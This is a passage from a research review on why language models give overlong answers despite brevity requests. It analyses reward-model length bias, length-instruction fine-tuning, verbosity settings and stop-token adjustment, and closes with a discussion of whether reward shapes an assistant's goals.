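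Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found reward models whose choices depended little on the prompt. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant comparisons, starting from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On unseen pairs, the reward models picked the preferred answer 56% to 64% of the time. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and the models made the same choice as before about nine times out of ten.

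The researchers then tested whether the reward models follow a length request. GPT-4o rewrote preferred answers to produce two versions with the same meaning but different lengths. The prompt stated a limit between the two lengths, so only one version complied. The reward models chose that version 49% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. The test appears to mix maximum and minimum lengths, so a model that always chose the longer version would also score about 50%. The result therefore shows that the limit hardly affected the choice, but it doesn't rule out a length bias.

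Two of these reward models were built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cai and colleagues also trained the same two models as assistants, using ordinary DPO on the same comparisons, and these assistants kept to the stated maximum length in 90% and 88% of cases, respectively. A model can therefore write to a limit even when a reward model built from it barely rewards doing so. None of the studies discussed here ran this test on the leading public reward models or on those behind commercial assistants.

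### Adding limits to existing comparisons

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which creates the missing examples from ordinary preference pairs. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 words and the other has 120. LIFT adds two versions of the prompt. One sets a limit of 310 words, which both answers meet, so the 300-word answer stays preferred. The other sets a random limit between the two lengths, such as 200 words. The 300-word answer breaks that limit, so the 120-word answer becomes the preferred one. If the preferred answer is the shorter one to begin with, it stays preferred under both limits.

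Training also keeps the original prompt, so the same two answers appear three times, and the longer one is preferred in two of them. If the score ignored the prompt, the best-fitting gap would be ln 2, or 0.69 points, in favour of the longer answer, and that preference is wrong whenever the limit is 200 words. The model can fit all three labels only by taking the limit into account.

The researchers applied this rule to 2,977 OpenAssistant pairs, which gave 5,954 new examples. Under the rule, 1,894 of these reverse the original label. The paper reports 1,083, which looks like a mistake because that is its count of pairs in which the preferred answer was already shorter.

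They then trained Llama models with DPO, either on the original pairs alone or on those pairs plus the new examples. They tested the models on AlpacaEval-LI, which counts any answer over the length limit as a loss.

| Starting model | Violation rate, ordinary DPO | Violation rate, LIFT | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
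| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

The higher win rates come mostly from the drop in violations. Among answers that met the limit, the Llama 2 base model won about 13% of the time after ordinary DPO and 15% after LIFT, and the Llama 3 base model won about 12% of the time after either method. This comparison is rough because the two versions of each model met the limit on different prompts, but it suggests that LIFT left writing quality about the same.

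Quality also stayed fairly close to that of ordinary DPO when the prompt stated no length limit. Win rates on ordinary AlpacaEval differed by −3.1 to +1.3 percentage points, with the largest loss for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

LIFT trained the models to fit their answers to the limit rather than to be terse in general. Without a limit, the Llama 2 base model averaged 220 words after LIFT and 211 after ordinary DPO. With a limit, the LIFT version's average fell to 151. Under a limit, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 161 words after LIFT and 143 after ordinary DPO, yet it broke fewer limits after LIFT, so it had become better at using the space allowed.

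Keeping to a limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In one test prompt, a user asked for help improving their handwriting. Without a limit, the LIFT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 456 words. With a limit of 20 words, it replied only, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With a limit of 40, it gave some advice in 31 words. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem in LIFEBench, where the most common pattern was poor quality under very short limits and a peak at around 512 or 1,024 words.

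LIFT shows that these models could learn to keep to a limit from about 6,000 added examples, so they were capable of writing short answers. It can't show why they wrote too much before. The examples teach a model what a word limit means and also reward it for obeying, so the improvement would look the same whether the model had misunderstood limits or had understood them but lacked an incentive to follow them. Every added limit used the same sentence with a different number, so the results also don't show how the models would respond to "be brief".

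Most of the limits in LIFT's training data were between 50 and 300 words. A later training set, from *LARFT* (2026), has 8,732 examples with lengths from 10 to 4,000 words.

### When a model learns the phrase but not the number

The shorter answer is preferred in 4,060 of LIFT's 5,954 examples (68%), so a model could do fairly well by choosing the shorter answer whenever the prompt contains "words or less", regardless of the word limit.

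Cai and colleagues saw what looks like this behaviour when they tested LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds minimum lengths. After DPO on the LIFT-plus data, a Llama 3.1 8B base model wrote seven words on average when the limits averaged 180. It met nearly every limit, but its answers were almost never judged better than those of the model it started from.

The original LIFT models didn't collapse in this way, possibly because the researchers checked win rates on separate validation questions during training and stopped when the win rates fell. That check would have ruled out a version that wrote seven-word answers.

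### Comparing two prompts for the same answer

To remove the shortcut, Cai and colleagues changed what the reward model compares. Ordinary training holds the prompt fixed and compares two answers. Response-conditioned training holds the answer fixed and compares two prompts, x and x′, to learn which one the answer y suits better:

P(y suits x better than x′) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x′, y)))]

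In the example with 300 and 120 words, the 300-word answer breaks the 200-word limit, so it should score higher for the plain question than for the same question with the limit. The 120-word answer should score higher with the limit than without it. Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so if a reward model gives a bonus for every word, the bonus cancels out and can't help predict the label. The model has to learn how the answer's length relates to the number in the prompt.

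Both comparisons are necessary. If a reward model were trained only on examples where a long answer breaks a length limit, it could learn to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit. Reward models that Cai and colleagues trained on just one of the two comparisons scored the compliant answer higher only 33% to 46% of the time.

Trained on both comparisons plus the ordinary ones, the reward models chose the compliant answer 85% to 93% of the time. They also got better at judging content: on rewritten pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, their accuracy was 70% to 73%, compared with 54% to 61% after ordinary training. Since the same networks could learn to take length requests into account, the original reward models disregarded those requests because of how they were trained.

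Cai and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO by replacing each score with the policy's implicit reward. The table shows how four models responded to AlpacaEval-LI's maximum lengths. Each cell gives the share of limits the model met, its average answer length in words, and how often GPT-4o judged its answer better than the starting model's.

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | LIFT-plus | Response-conditioned DPO |
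|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 6%, 544 words, 34% | 87%, 107 words, 1% | 82%, 177 words, 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 90%, 137 words, 32% | 100%, 24 words, 3% | 100%, 108 words, 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 14%, 424 words, 35% | 99%, 7 words, 0.3% | 95%, 119 words, 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88%, 150 words, 44% | 100%, 35 words, 1% | 100%, 90 words, 65% |

The response-conditioned models met most or all of the limits without reducing their answers to fragments. But the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, which favours shorter answers and may have raised these win rates. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also used, on average, only half the words the limits allowed, so it may still have treated any limit partly as a general request for a short answer.

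After ordinary DPO, the two Instruct models met 88% to 90% of the length limits, while the two base models met 6% to 14%. All four were trained on the same comparisons, which contained no added limits, so the Instruct models must have learned to follow limits during their developers' earlier training. An assistant can therefore still follow length requests after training with a reward that doesn't account for them.

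### Verbosity settings

Some AI companies let customers choose a level of detail. In 2025, OpenAI added a verbosity setting for developers, with the values low, medium and high, separate from the setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* says the verbosity setting helps control whether answers are short or comprehensive. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* describes how the coding tool Cursor combined this setting with prompt instructions to get short status messages but detailed code.

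OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide with worked examples, calls the verbosity setting a hint, so it isn't a hard limit. OpenAI sent GPT-5 mini two prompts at each verbosity level and counted the output tokens.

| Prompt | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

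The guide gives little evidence for its conclusion that the setting "reliably scales" length and depth, since it shows only one answer per level to each of two prompts. The token counts also seem to include hidden reasoning, because the low-verbosity program's 14 lines of code are far too few to account for 575 tokens.

Even that program times the sorting and prints the first and last ten numbers, which the prompt didn't ask for. A developer may find these additions useful, but they are still excess length at the lowest setting.

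These examples show that one model can write at several lengths without any change to the user's prompt. They don't show whether GPT-5 mini would have written the shorter version if the user had asked for it in words. They also don't show much about how the setting works. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user complained that "low" had no effect. Someone in the same thread claims that the setting reaches the model as a line of text that rates the desired verbosity from 1 to 10. If this unverified account is right, the "low" setting is itself a request for brevity, and it works only as well as OpenAI has trained the model to follow it.

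Developers can also shorten a model's default answers for everyone, though this doesn't teach the model to adjust length when the request changes. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, reports that its four-billion-parameter model for answering questions about images averaged about 30 tokens per response. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model, averaged 1,284 tokens and was about one percentage point more accurate.

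### Changing when the model stops

A model ends its answer when it generates a stop token, and software can make that token more likely without retraining the model. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MinimalLM that does this. The researchers first tried to detect redundant text, but the redundancy signal changed only 12 of 24,021 token choices, and stopping at redundant passages often lost useful content that came later.

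MinimalLM instead raises the stop token's score as the answer gets longer:

new stop score = old stop score + gate × u × 1.1 × progress × gap

The gap is the difference in score between the highest-scoring token and the stop token. Progress rises from 0 to 1 between two length thresholds, which the researchers set for each model from its usual answer lengths. The factor u depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token. The gate is 1 if the text has reached the end of a sentence or a closed block of code, and 0 otherwise.

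Suppose the gate and u are both 1. MinimalLM raises progress to the power 1.5 so that it grows slowly at first. Halfway between the thresholds, progress is 0.5^1.5, or 0.35, so the adjustment closes 39% of the gap and the model keeps writing. At the upper threshold, the adjustment closes 110% of the gap, so the stop token has the highest score and the answer ends.

MinimalLM also includes a plain instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. Alyosify and colleagues tested each part of MinimalLM separately on three open models and 330 questions. Another language model, Phi-4, rated quality from 1 to 10.

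| Method | Tokens saved | Answers cut off | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Stop adjustment only, no gate or final check | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| MinimalLM without the instruction | 19.8% | 0.3% | 8.22 |
| Full MinimalLM | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

The instruction alone produced nearly all of the saving, and adding control over stopping increased it by only 2.3 percentage points. The addition made the most difference for Mistral-7B, where it raised the saving from 17.5% to 23.1%. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the saving only from 68.4% to 68.8%.

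When Alyosify and colleagues cut the unmodified answers to the same length as MinimalLM's, quality fell to 6.46, or 6.82 if they trimmed each answer back to its last complete sentence. The cut answers kept more of the original content than MinimalLM's did (58% against 37%), but a model given the target length from the start can select what to include and finish the answer properly.

MinimalLM's answers were shorter, but Phi-4 flagged requested information as missing from 22.9% of them, compared with 12.6% of the unmodified answers. Phi-4's labels matched a human reader's only weakly and tended to overreport omissions, so the difference is more informative than either rate.

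A fixed target can also be wrong for the question. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, the answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260, apparently because the model wrote towards the 200-word target. The stop adjustment takes effect only after about 380 tokens, so it would not shorten a 100-token paragraph about Jupiter to a single word.

The instruction-only result shows that these models could write much shorter answers when given a numerical length target, with only a small loss in rated quality. The stop adjustment reveals less about why answers run long, because it overrides the point where the model would end its answer. It would shorten an answer whether the model had misread the request, learned to favour length or rarely seen short answers in training.

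## Why answers stay long after a brevity request

Suppose an assistant responds to "be brief" with 105 tokens when the user wanted about 80. Training may have rewarded longer answers, or the assistant may take "brief" to mean about 105 tokens. Other causes could also add 25 tokens, so we can't identify the cause from the answer's length alone. But the explanations imply different results when the request, the training or the question changes.

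| Explanation | Why the answer runs long | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward proxy | Training against a reward that rises with length made all answers longer | The excess grows during preference training, and shrinks if the reward stops favouring length |
| Vague or misread request | The model takes "brief" to mean more words than the user does | A stated number removes most of the excess |
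| Poor length control | The model loses track of how much it has written | Errors in both directions, even when the request states a number |
| Uncertainty | The model doesn't know the answer, so it hedges or lists several | The excess is concentrated on questions the model gets wrong |
| Useful working | The extra text helps the model reach the right answer | Accuracy falls when the text goes |
| Imitation | The examples used in fine-tuning were long | The excess is there before preference training starts |

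More than one of these causes can contribute to the same long answer. InstructGPT's rambling answer about the pumpkin may have two, since its reward seems to have favoured hedging and the question had an uncertain answer. A cause can also matter for some questions and not others. Uncertainty can hardly explain why an assistant writes a paragraph when asked for the largest planet, because any current assistant can name Jupiter.

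### How a reward lengthens an answer to a clear request

The earlier bell-curve example can be extended to a brevity request. In that example the reward rose by 0.002 points per token, β was 0.05, and training moved the average answer from 200 tokens to 344. Now suppose the user adds "be brief" and the starting model understands perfectly. Its answers average 80 tokens, with a standard deviation of 25. If the reward has the same slope as before,

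shift = slope × variance / β = 0.002 × 625 / 0.05 = 25 tokens

The trained model's brief answers therefore average 105 tokens. The extra 25 tokens are worth only 0.05 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a labeller would prefer the longer answer 51% of the time. A developer who read a few dozen pairs would not notice this preference.

The shift is much smaller than the 144 tokens added to ordinary answers, because brief answers vary less in length. As a result, the usual measures of obedience improve even though the brief answer becomes longer. Before training, the request cuts the average answer from 200 tokens to 80, or by 60%. After training, it cuts the average from 344 to 105, or by 69%. If the question needs 30 tokens, the residual share falls from 29% to 24%.

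Replacing "be brief" with a number, such as "at most 80 tokens", may not show why answers are too long. A model that had misread "brief" should do much better with the number. But the number may also make answer lengths vary less, which would weaken the effect of a reward for length. If the standard deviation falls to 5 tokens, the same reward in the calculation above adds only one token. An exact limit could therefore fix the wordiness whether the cause was a vague request or a reward for length.

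All of this assumes that reward rises with length as much after a brevity request as it does without one. A reward model trained on suitable comparisons might give longer answers no extra reward after such a request, or might give them less. But the reward curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted was steepest below about 100 tokens, where brief answers fall. They fitted it to ordinary preference data, so it may look different when users ask for short answers.

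### Whether "brief" is too vague

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that words such as "brief" and "concise" often fail to control length. The Google DeepMind team started with 100 how-to questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?" Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these prompts one concept at a time to make another model keep to a word limit. An edit succeeded if the reply had fewer than 50 words, but the researchers didn't tell Gemini that number. After about 2,500 edits, Gemini listed the strategies that tended to work or fail for each model.

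Asking for a "brief" or "concise" reply without giving a number or a format failed with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Asking for a low word count worked, as did asking GPT-5 for "a short paragraph".

This is weaker evidence of vagueness than it sounds, because any reply of 50 words or more counts as a failure. "Briefly" would fail even if it cut an omelette recipe from 400 words to 90. GPT-5's failures also include a maximum of 100 words, which a 90-word reply would obey while still failing the test. Kalibhat and colleagues give no average lengths, so readers can't tell how far the vague words shortened the replies. The lists are also a language model's summaries of the results. The lists for GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano are nearly identical, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash puts "short and to the point" among the successes and "short" among the failures.

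The experiment is better evidence that these models can write short answers with the right prompt. On new questions, Kalibhat and colleagues got GPT-5 to answer in under 50 words 86% of the time when Gemini could consult its list, compared with 33% when it couldn't.

Other work shows that a brevity request can shorten answers a great deal even without a word limit. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory. When its prompt asked for responses "as short as possible while still being persuasive", the AI wrote an average of 588 words over three replies, compared with 1,226 under the standard prompt. The number of claims fell less, from 26.2 to 17.7, so the shorter conversations contained about three claims per 100 words instead of two.

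Even so, the "as short as possible" replies averaged 196 words. Persuasion may have needed that many, or the AI might have been able to cut further. A worded request like "be brief" is vague in the limited sense that it calls for a shorter answer without specifying how much shorter.

Models can also exceed a word limit because they treat it as a target. GPT-4 Turbo broke 49% of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI. Its answers averaged 187 words, and the limits averaged about 180 in the version of the test that Cai and colleagues used. A model that took "180 words or less" to mean "about 180 words", and missed equally often on each side, would break half of its limits. Llama 3 70B averaged 154 words and broke only 10%, as would a model that aimed below the limit. Averages can't prove this interpretation, but it fits the figures without assuming that models prefer longer answers.

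### Losing track of length

To test how well models track the length of their output, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked each model in LIFEBench to end its text with a word count. Models that overshot short limits gave counts below the true length, and models that fell short of long targets gave counts above it. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the length the prompt had requested, regardless of how much it had written.

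Miscounting words can explain why some answers are too short and others too long, which a reward for length alone can't. But the published plot covers only requests for more than 128 words, and people who ask for brevity often want fewer. GPT-4o and o3-mini kept almost perfectly to a 32-word limit, so poor counting probably isn't why strong models write too much when asked for short answers.

Some models can also check the length of their answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, it wrote a draft, counted the words and revised if it missed the limit. This helped somewhat with short limits but failed with long ones.

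Long prompts make the length of the answer harder to control. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave 26 models the same text at three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and asked for a continuation of a set length. For 21 of the models, the length score fell markedly as the input grew. A model is therefore likely to have more trouble keeping a summary short when the user pastes in a long report.

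### Text added under uncertainty

Zhang, Das and Zhang argue that models use more words when they are unsure, much as people hesitate, and call this verbosity compensation. In the test described earlier, where any response of more than three tokens counted as verbose, they also measured recall, the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the response. Averaged over 14 models and five datasets, recall was 12 percentage points lower for verbose responses than for concise ones, and it was lower in 63 of the 70 model-dataset combinations. Recall should favour longer responses, because they have more chances to include the right words.

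Uncertainty rose with length in all four models where it was measured. The measure for the three open models was perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words a low probability. The fourth was a commercial model whose probabilities couldn't be used in the same way, so the measure was how much its repeated answers differed.

They also suggest how uncertainty could make answers longer. When a model is confident, the token that carries the answer is far more probable than the alternatives. When it isn't, the probabilities are more even, and the model may start with a safe word, such as one from the question. That word rarely completes a sentence, so the model has to continue.

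Part of the recall gap comes from how Zhang, Das and Zhang chose the questions. Every correct answer had at most three tokens, so a correct response could easily be short, while a wrong one could be any length. They also didn't manipulate uncertainty, so a hard question might make a model unsure and, separately, seem to need a longer reply.

Another of their experiments can be used to check that possibility. Whenever one model gave a verbose response, they passed the question to a stronger model, so the final response was verbose only if both models had been. Gemma 2 9B was verbose on 36.7% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 18.2%. If verbosity depended only on the question, Gemma would have been verbose on every question where Gemini was, and 18.2% of final responses would have been verbose. If the two models' verbosity were unrelated, the share would have been about 7.5%. The actual share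 was 11.6%, and in the other two pairs of models the overlap was also closer to chance than to the maximum. The question matters, but most of the verbosity depends on the model, perhaps on which answers it knows.

Two figures given earlier also need correcting, based on the rates listed for this experiment. The 50.4% that Zhang, Das and Zhang highlight for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset, and GPT-4o averaged 29.4% across all five. Mistral 7B averaged 53.6% across the five, not 74.2%.

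*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer, and that simple length statistics often detected them as well as more elaborate methods did. That is a correlation, but an experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer to showing the cause. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, using a yes-or-no reward that draws on retrieved documents to penalise false statements. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction came from claims that weren't correct.

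The model dropped so many bad claims and so few good ones that it must have had some internal sign of which were doubtful. It had presumably kept the doubtful claims because its earlier training didn't penalize them enough. If so, the padding in this case was text the model was unsure about, and the reward determined whether it stayed. The experiment concerned default answers, though, and a model asked to be brief may already leave out its least certain claims.

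### Whether the extra text improves the answer

Hakim reports that the larger models did much better on the 115 selected problems when prompted to be brief. If the extra text had helped them reach the right answer, cutting it should have made them less accurate. Hakim concludes that large models fail these problems because they elaborate too much.

The results for each dataset suggest another cause. The last two columns of the table give the smaller models' lead over the larger ones in percentage points, so a negative number means the larger models did better.

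| Dataset | Problems | Form of answer that the ordinary prompt asked for | Lead, ordinary prompt | Lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | None stated | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | None stated | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | None stated | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | A solution | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ | 34 | Only "Yes" or "No" | 23.5 | 24.3 |

ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM are multiple-choice tests. Their ordinary prompt was the question followed by the word "Answer". The brief prompt identified the question as multiple choice and included an instruction to answer with a letter. Hakim's scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no letter, so a model that gave the right option in words could lose the point. The lead shrank by 34 to 53 points on these tests. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already specified the form of the answer, the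 lead didn't shrink.

Hakim attributes the BoolQ result to the reading passages, which may need more elaboration, but the format could also explain the pattern. Hakim checked the scoring program on 200 responses and found it 98.5% accurate, but does not explain how the check treated a right answer with no letter.

GSM8K gives the cleanest comparison because both prompts asked for a solution to a math problem. The lead reversed there too, which supports Hakim, but the dataset contributed only 13 problems. One of the scoring rules also accepts a number that follows an equals sign, and a long solution has more intermediate results that could be mistakenly scored as the answer.

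Hakim chose problems that large models had failed and small models had solved. That selection would produce some gain by itself, because almost any change of prompt would tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small models', which did fall by 3.1 points. Testing a prompt that reworded the question without asking for brevity would show how much of the gain came from selection.

If long answers were causing the failures, these 115 problems should also have received longer answers than the rest. The difference was statistically significant only on BoolQ, where the averages were 121 and 104 tokens. BoolQ is also the only dataset where brevity didn't narrow the gap. The difference on MMLU-STEM was close to significant.

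Writing out some reasoning does seem to improve accuracy. When the prompt asked for only the answer, the larger models' accuracy was 61.7%, about five points lower than with the brief prompt.

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, found that most models gave more misinformation when the prompt told them to be concise. Language models graded the answers and might have been biased toward longer ones, so the researchers reviewed 50 graded answers written under the instruction and 50 written without it. They found three grading errors in each group, so biased grading probably doesn't explain the result, although a sample of that size could miss a modest bias.

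Brevity could plausibly help in school mathematics, because once a model has solved a problem, further text mostly adds chances to make a mistake. It could plausibly hurt when a user's question rests on a false belief, because the sentences left out may be the ones that would have corrected it.

Conclusions about accuracy also depend on whether researchers count errors per answer or per claim. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked one model 50 questions with the same source documents, requesting one short sentence, an ordinary answer or a detailed one. The short answers scored best for faithfulness to the documents, but only because they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The documents supported a larger share of the claims in the detailed answers.

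In reasoning models, much of the extra text appears in incorrect responses. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes training that favoured shorter responses and cut their length by 30% to 60% without a significant loss of accuracy, mostly by shortening incorrect responses. The need to work through a problem also explains a long visible answer less well when the model has already done hidden reasoning. If that need were the main cause, switching on reasoning should shorten the visible answer, but Borisov and colleagues found no consistent effect.

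### Evidence against a simple reward explanation

Base models, which have had no preference training, break length limits more often than assistants do. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that the Llama 3 8B base model broke 71.6% of the stated limits, while the Instruct version broke 7.0%. The Llama 2 70B base model broke 62.6%, and the Chat version broke 28.2%. If preference training were the main cause of overlong answers, the assistants should have broken more limits than the base models.

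The comparison is weaker evidence against a length-bias explanation than it seems, because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions or to stop when it has answered. The Llama 3 base model averaged 1,935 words under limits that its Instruct version met with 145. These figures show that turning a base model into an assistant makes it better at keeping to limits overall, but a reward for length could still have undone part of that improvement.

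Hakim suggests that preference training is a plausible cause of the large models' wordiness, and briefly claims that verbosity differs more among instruction-tuned models than among base models. The paper gives no lengths to support this second claim, so it is a conjecture. Hakim could have published a direct comparison, since the 31 models include both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B.

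A more informative comparison changes only the length term in training. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Llama 2 70B with ordinary DPO and with Park and colleagues' length-penalised version at two penalty strengths. The last row of the table shows results for LIFT, which adds training examples with stated length limits.

| Training | Mean words, no limit | Over limit when not stated | Mean words, with limit | Over limit when stated |
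|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 211 | 60.7% | 216 | 65.8% |
| Weak length penalty | 204 | 57.9% | 217 | 63.8% |
| Stronger length penalty | 187 | 48.6% | 178 | 45.0% |
| LIFT | 220 | 65.7% | 151 | 7.1% |

After ordinary DPO, stating a limit did not shorten the answers. The stronger penalty shortened them whether or not the prompt contained a limit, but adding a limit still made little difference. Only LIFT taught the model to respond to limits. Most of this model's violations therefore came from never having learned to act on a limit, and a reward for length can explain only a minority. The result may not apply to commercial assistants, which do shorten their answers when asked. It also comes from single training runs with DPO, and reinforcement learning could produce different results.

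The same work also reports a result that supports imitation as an explanation. After supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO on OpenAssistant answers, Llama 2 70B Chat broke 15.1% of stated limits, down from 28.2%, even though the longer answer was preferred in most of the training pairs. Its answers without a limit also shrank from 296 words to 218. The model may have learned the typical length of the new examples. But Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly changed after training on the same data, so imitation isn't a complete explanation either.

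Developers may have a reason to fine-tune on long examples. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites earlier work in which training on only the longest examples in a dataset was surprisingly hard to beat.

The choice of training problems can also affect length. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues note in *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) that developers often drop easy problems from reinforcement learning on mathematics to save computation. The remaining problems need long solutions, so the model gets little practice at short ones. When the researchers kept moderately easy problems and gave them slightly more weight, outputs stayed shorter even though training did not penalize length, and the model still learned to solve harder problems. Most of this output is reasoning, so the result applies to visible answers only by analogy.

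Four of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise verbosity, which is a further difficulty for the simple account. If a developer trained an assistant with one of these models, a reward for length would be an unlikely cause of wordy solutions to maths problems. But, as noted earlier, a reward model that penalises very long solutions may still favour extra text in a short answer.

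Answers that fall short of long targets are easier to reconcile with a reward for length. A reward can push a model slightly towards longer text even if the model has difficulty writing 8,192 words, so GPT-4o's failure to reach that target is weak evidence of how its reward affects a 50-word reply.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Developers could send the same brevity requests to a model before and after reinforcement learning. Any excess length that is already there beforehand can't come from the reward. If the reward caused the excess that appears afterwards, dividing the shift in average length by the variance of the starting answers' lengths should give slope / β for every request. In the invented example, both 144 / 3,600 and 25 / 625 equal 0.04. There is no reason to expect this constant ratio if training instead changed how the model interprets "brief". The test needs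 many answers to each prompt to estimate both the average and the variance of their lengths.

Training runs that differ only in the reward's length slope would be more decisive. The DPO comparison in the table above comes close, but it used numerical limits and a model that mostly failed to follow them. Fein and colleagues' correction would allow the test to be run with reinforcement learning. Removing the verbosity direction from the Allen Institute's reward model raised its accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A developer could train one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected version, then ask both for brief answers. If those answers had the same length, that reward model's response to verbosity would not be the cause of the excess length.

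Outsiders can run an easier test by questioning the assistant. In separate conversations, they could ask what length "be brief" implies for a given question, ask for a brief answer to it, and ask whether that answer is brief enough. A model that misinterprets the word should give a high number and approve its own long answer. If it gives 40 words as the right length, writes 100 and judges the result too long, misinterpretation is a poor explanation. If it instead puts the length of the 100-word answer at 45, it probably miscounted. The word-count experiment in LIFEBench tests only for miscounting.

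Asking the model to shorten its answer shows whether it could have written less, but not whether it understood the original request, because the follow-up also reveals that the first answer was too long. A model's explanation of "brief" is also imperfect evidence of how it understood the request, since training may shape its statements and its answers separately.

Researchers could fairly compare a request to be brief with a numerical limit by using the length the model itself gives for "brief" as the limit on the same question. Kalibhat and colleagues tried both kinds of request but recorded only whether each reply had fewer than 50 words. Measuring the lengths of repeated answers would show whether a numerical limit changes the average length, reduces the variation, or both. The variation matters because a reward for length has less effect when answers vary less in length.

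Testing the uncertainty account requires a different intervention. A researcher could put the answer in the prompt, such as the fact that a dataset has 3,029 examples, and then ask for the dataset's size in as few words as possible. If the extra text disappears, uncertainty probably caused it. If the model still adds a paragraph, uncertainty about the answer can't be the reason.

Tests with a single reply could also miss a brevity request whose effect wears off in later replies. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Guidance about quality made the code less verbose at the start, but verbosity then grew as fast as it did without the guidance. Repeating the tests over several turns would show whether the effect of "be brief" is also short-lived in conversation.

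## Whether the verbosity is a habit, a goal or weakness of will

If a developer ran these tests and traced part of an assistant's remaining verbosity to a reward that favoured length, they would know how the behaviour arose, but not whether the assistant has a motive for it. The extra text could be a habit that the form of the question triggers. It could serve a standing goal of being thorough, which competes with the user's request. It could also be weakness of will, if the assistant judges a short answer better but still writes a long one. A sceptic would say that the assistant has no motive and only computes probabilities for the next token.

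### A reward for length is not a desire for length

A reward model uses length as a proxy when it gives longer answers higher scores. A policy has a tendency toward length when it writes more after training than it did before. If the policy desired length, it would pursue it, and should take steps to make its answers longer even in unfamiliar situations.

Evidence that a model tends to write long answers doesn't show that its reward favored length, and evidence that the reward favored length doesn't show that the model has length as a goal. Under GRPO, mathematics outputs kept growing even though the reward ignored length. A reward that favors length can also have little effect on the policy, as when Singhal and colleagues' heavier drift penalty prevented most of the growth in WebGPT answers. *Two notions of a goal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a related distinction between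 the success metric that shapes an agent during training and the target states the agent pursues.

The best-known argument for distinguishing reward from desire is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot was processing something like "there is rubbish, so pick it up", the reward strengthens that. The robot had no thoughts about the button, so the reward couldn't strengthen any. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button.

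According to this argument, a high score for the paragraph answering the Jupiter question makes its tokens more likely next time. The policy doesn't need to represent the score or want it.

Turner's argument counts against the idea that a wordy assistant is pursuing reward, but it doesn't rule out a desire for length. He expects trained agents to care about things that coincided with reward, such as putting rubbish away. Length coincided with reward in many of the training runs described earlier, so a policy could in principle come to pursue length.

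Other writers dispute how widely the argument applies. Turner limited it to a family of training methods that includes PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the pseudonymous writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. That reply is most persuasive for systems that plan by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches this way for moves likely to win, but an assistant that simply generates one token after another does not.

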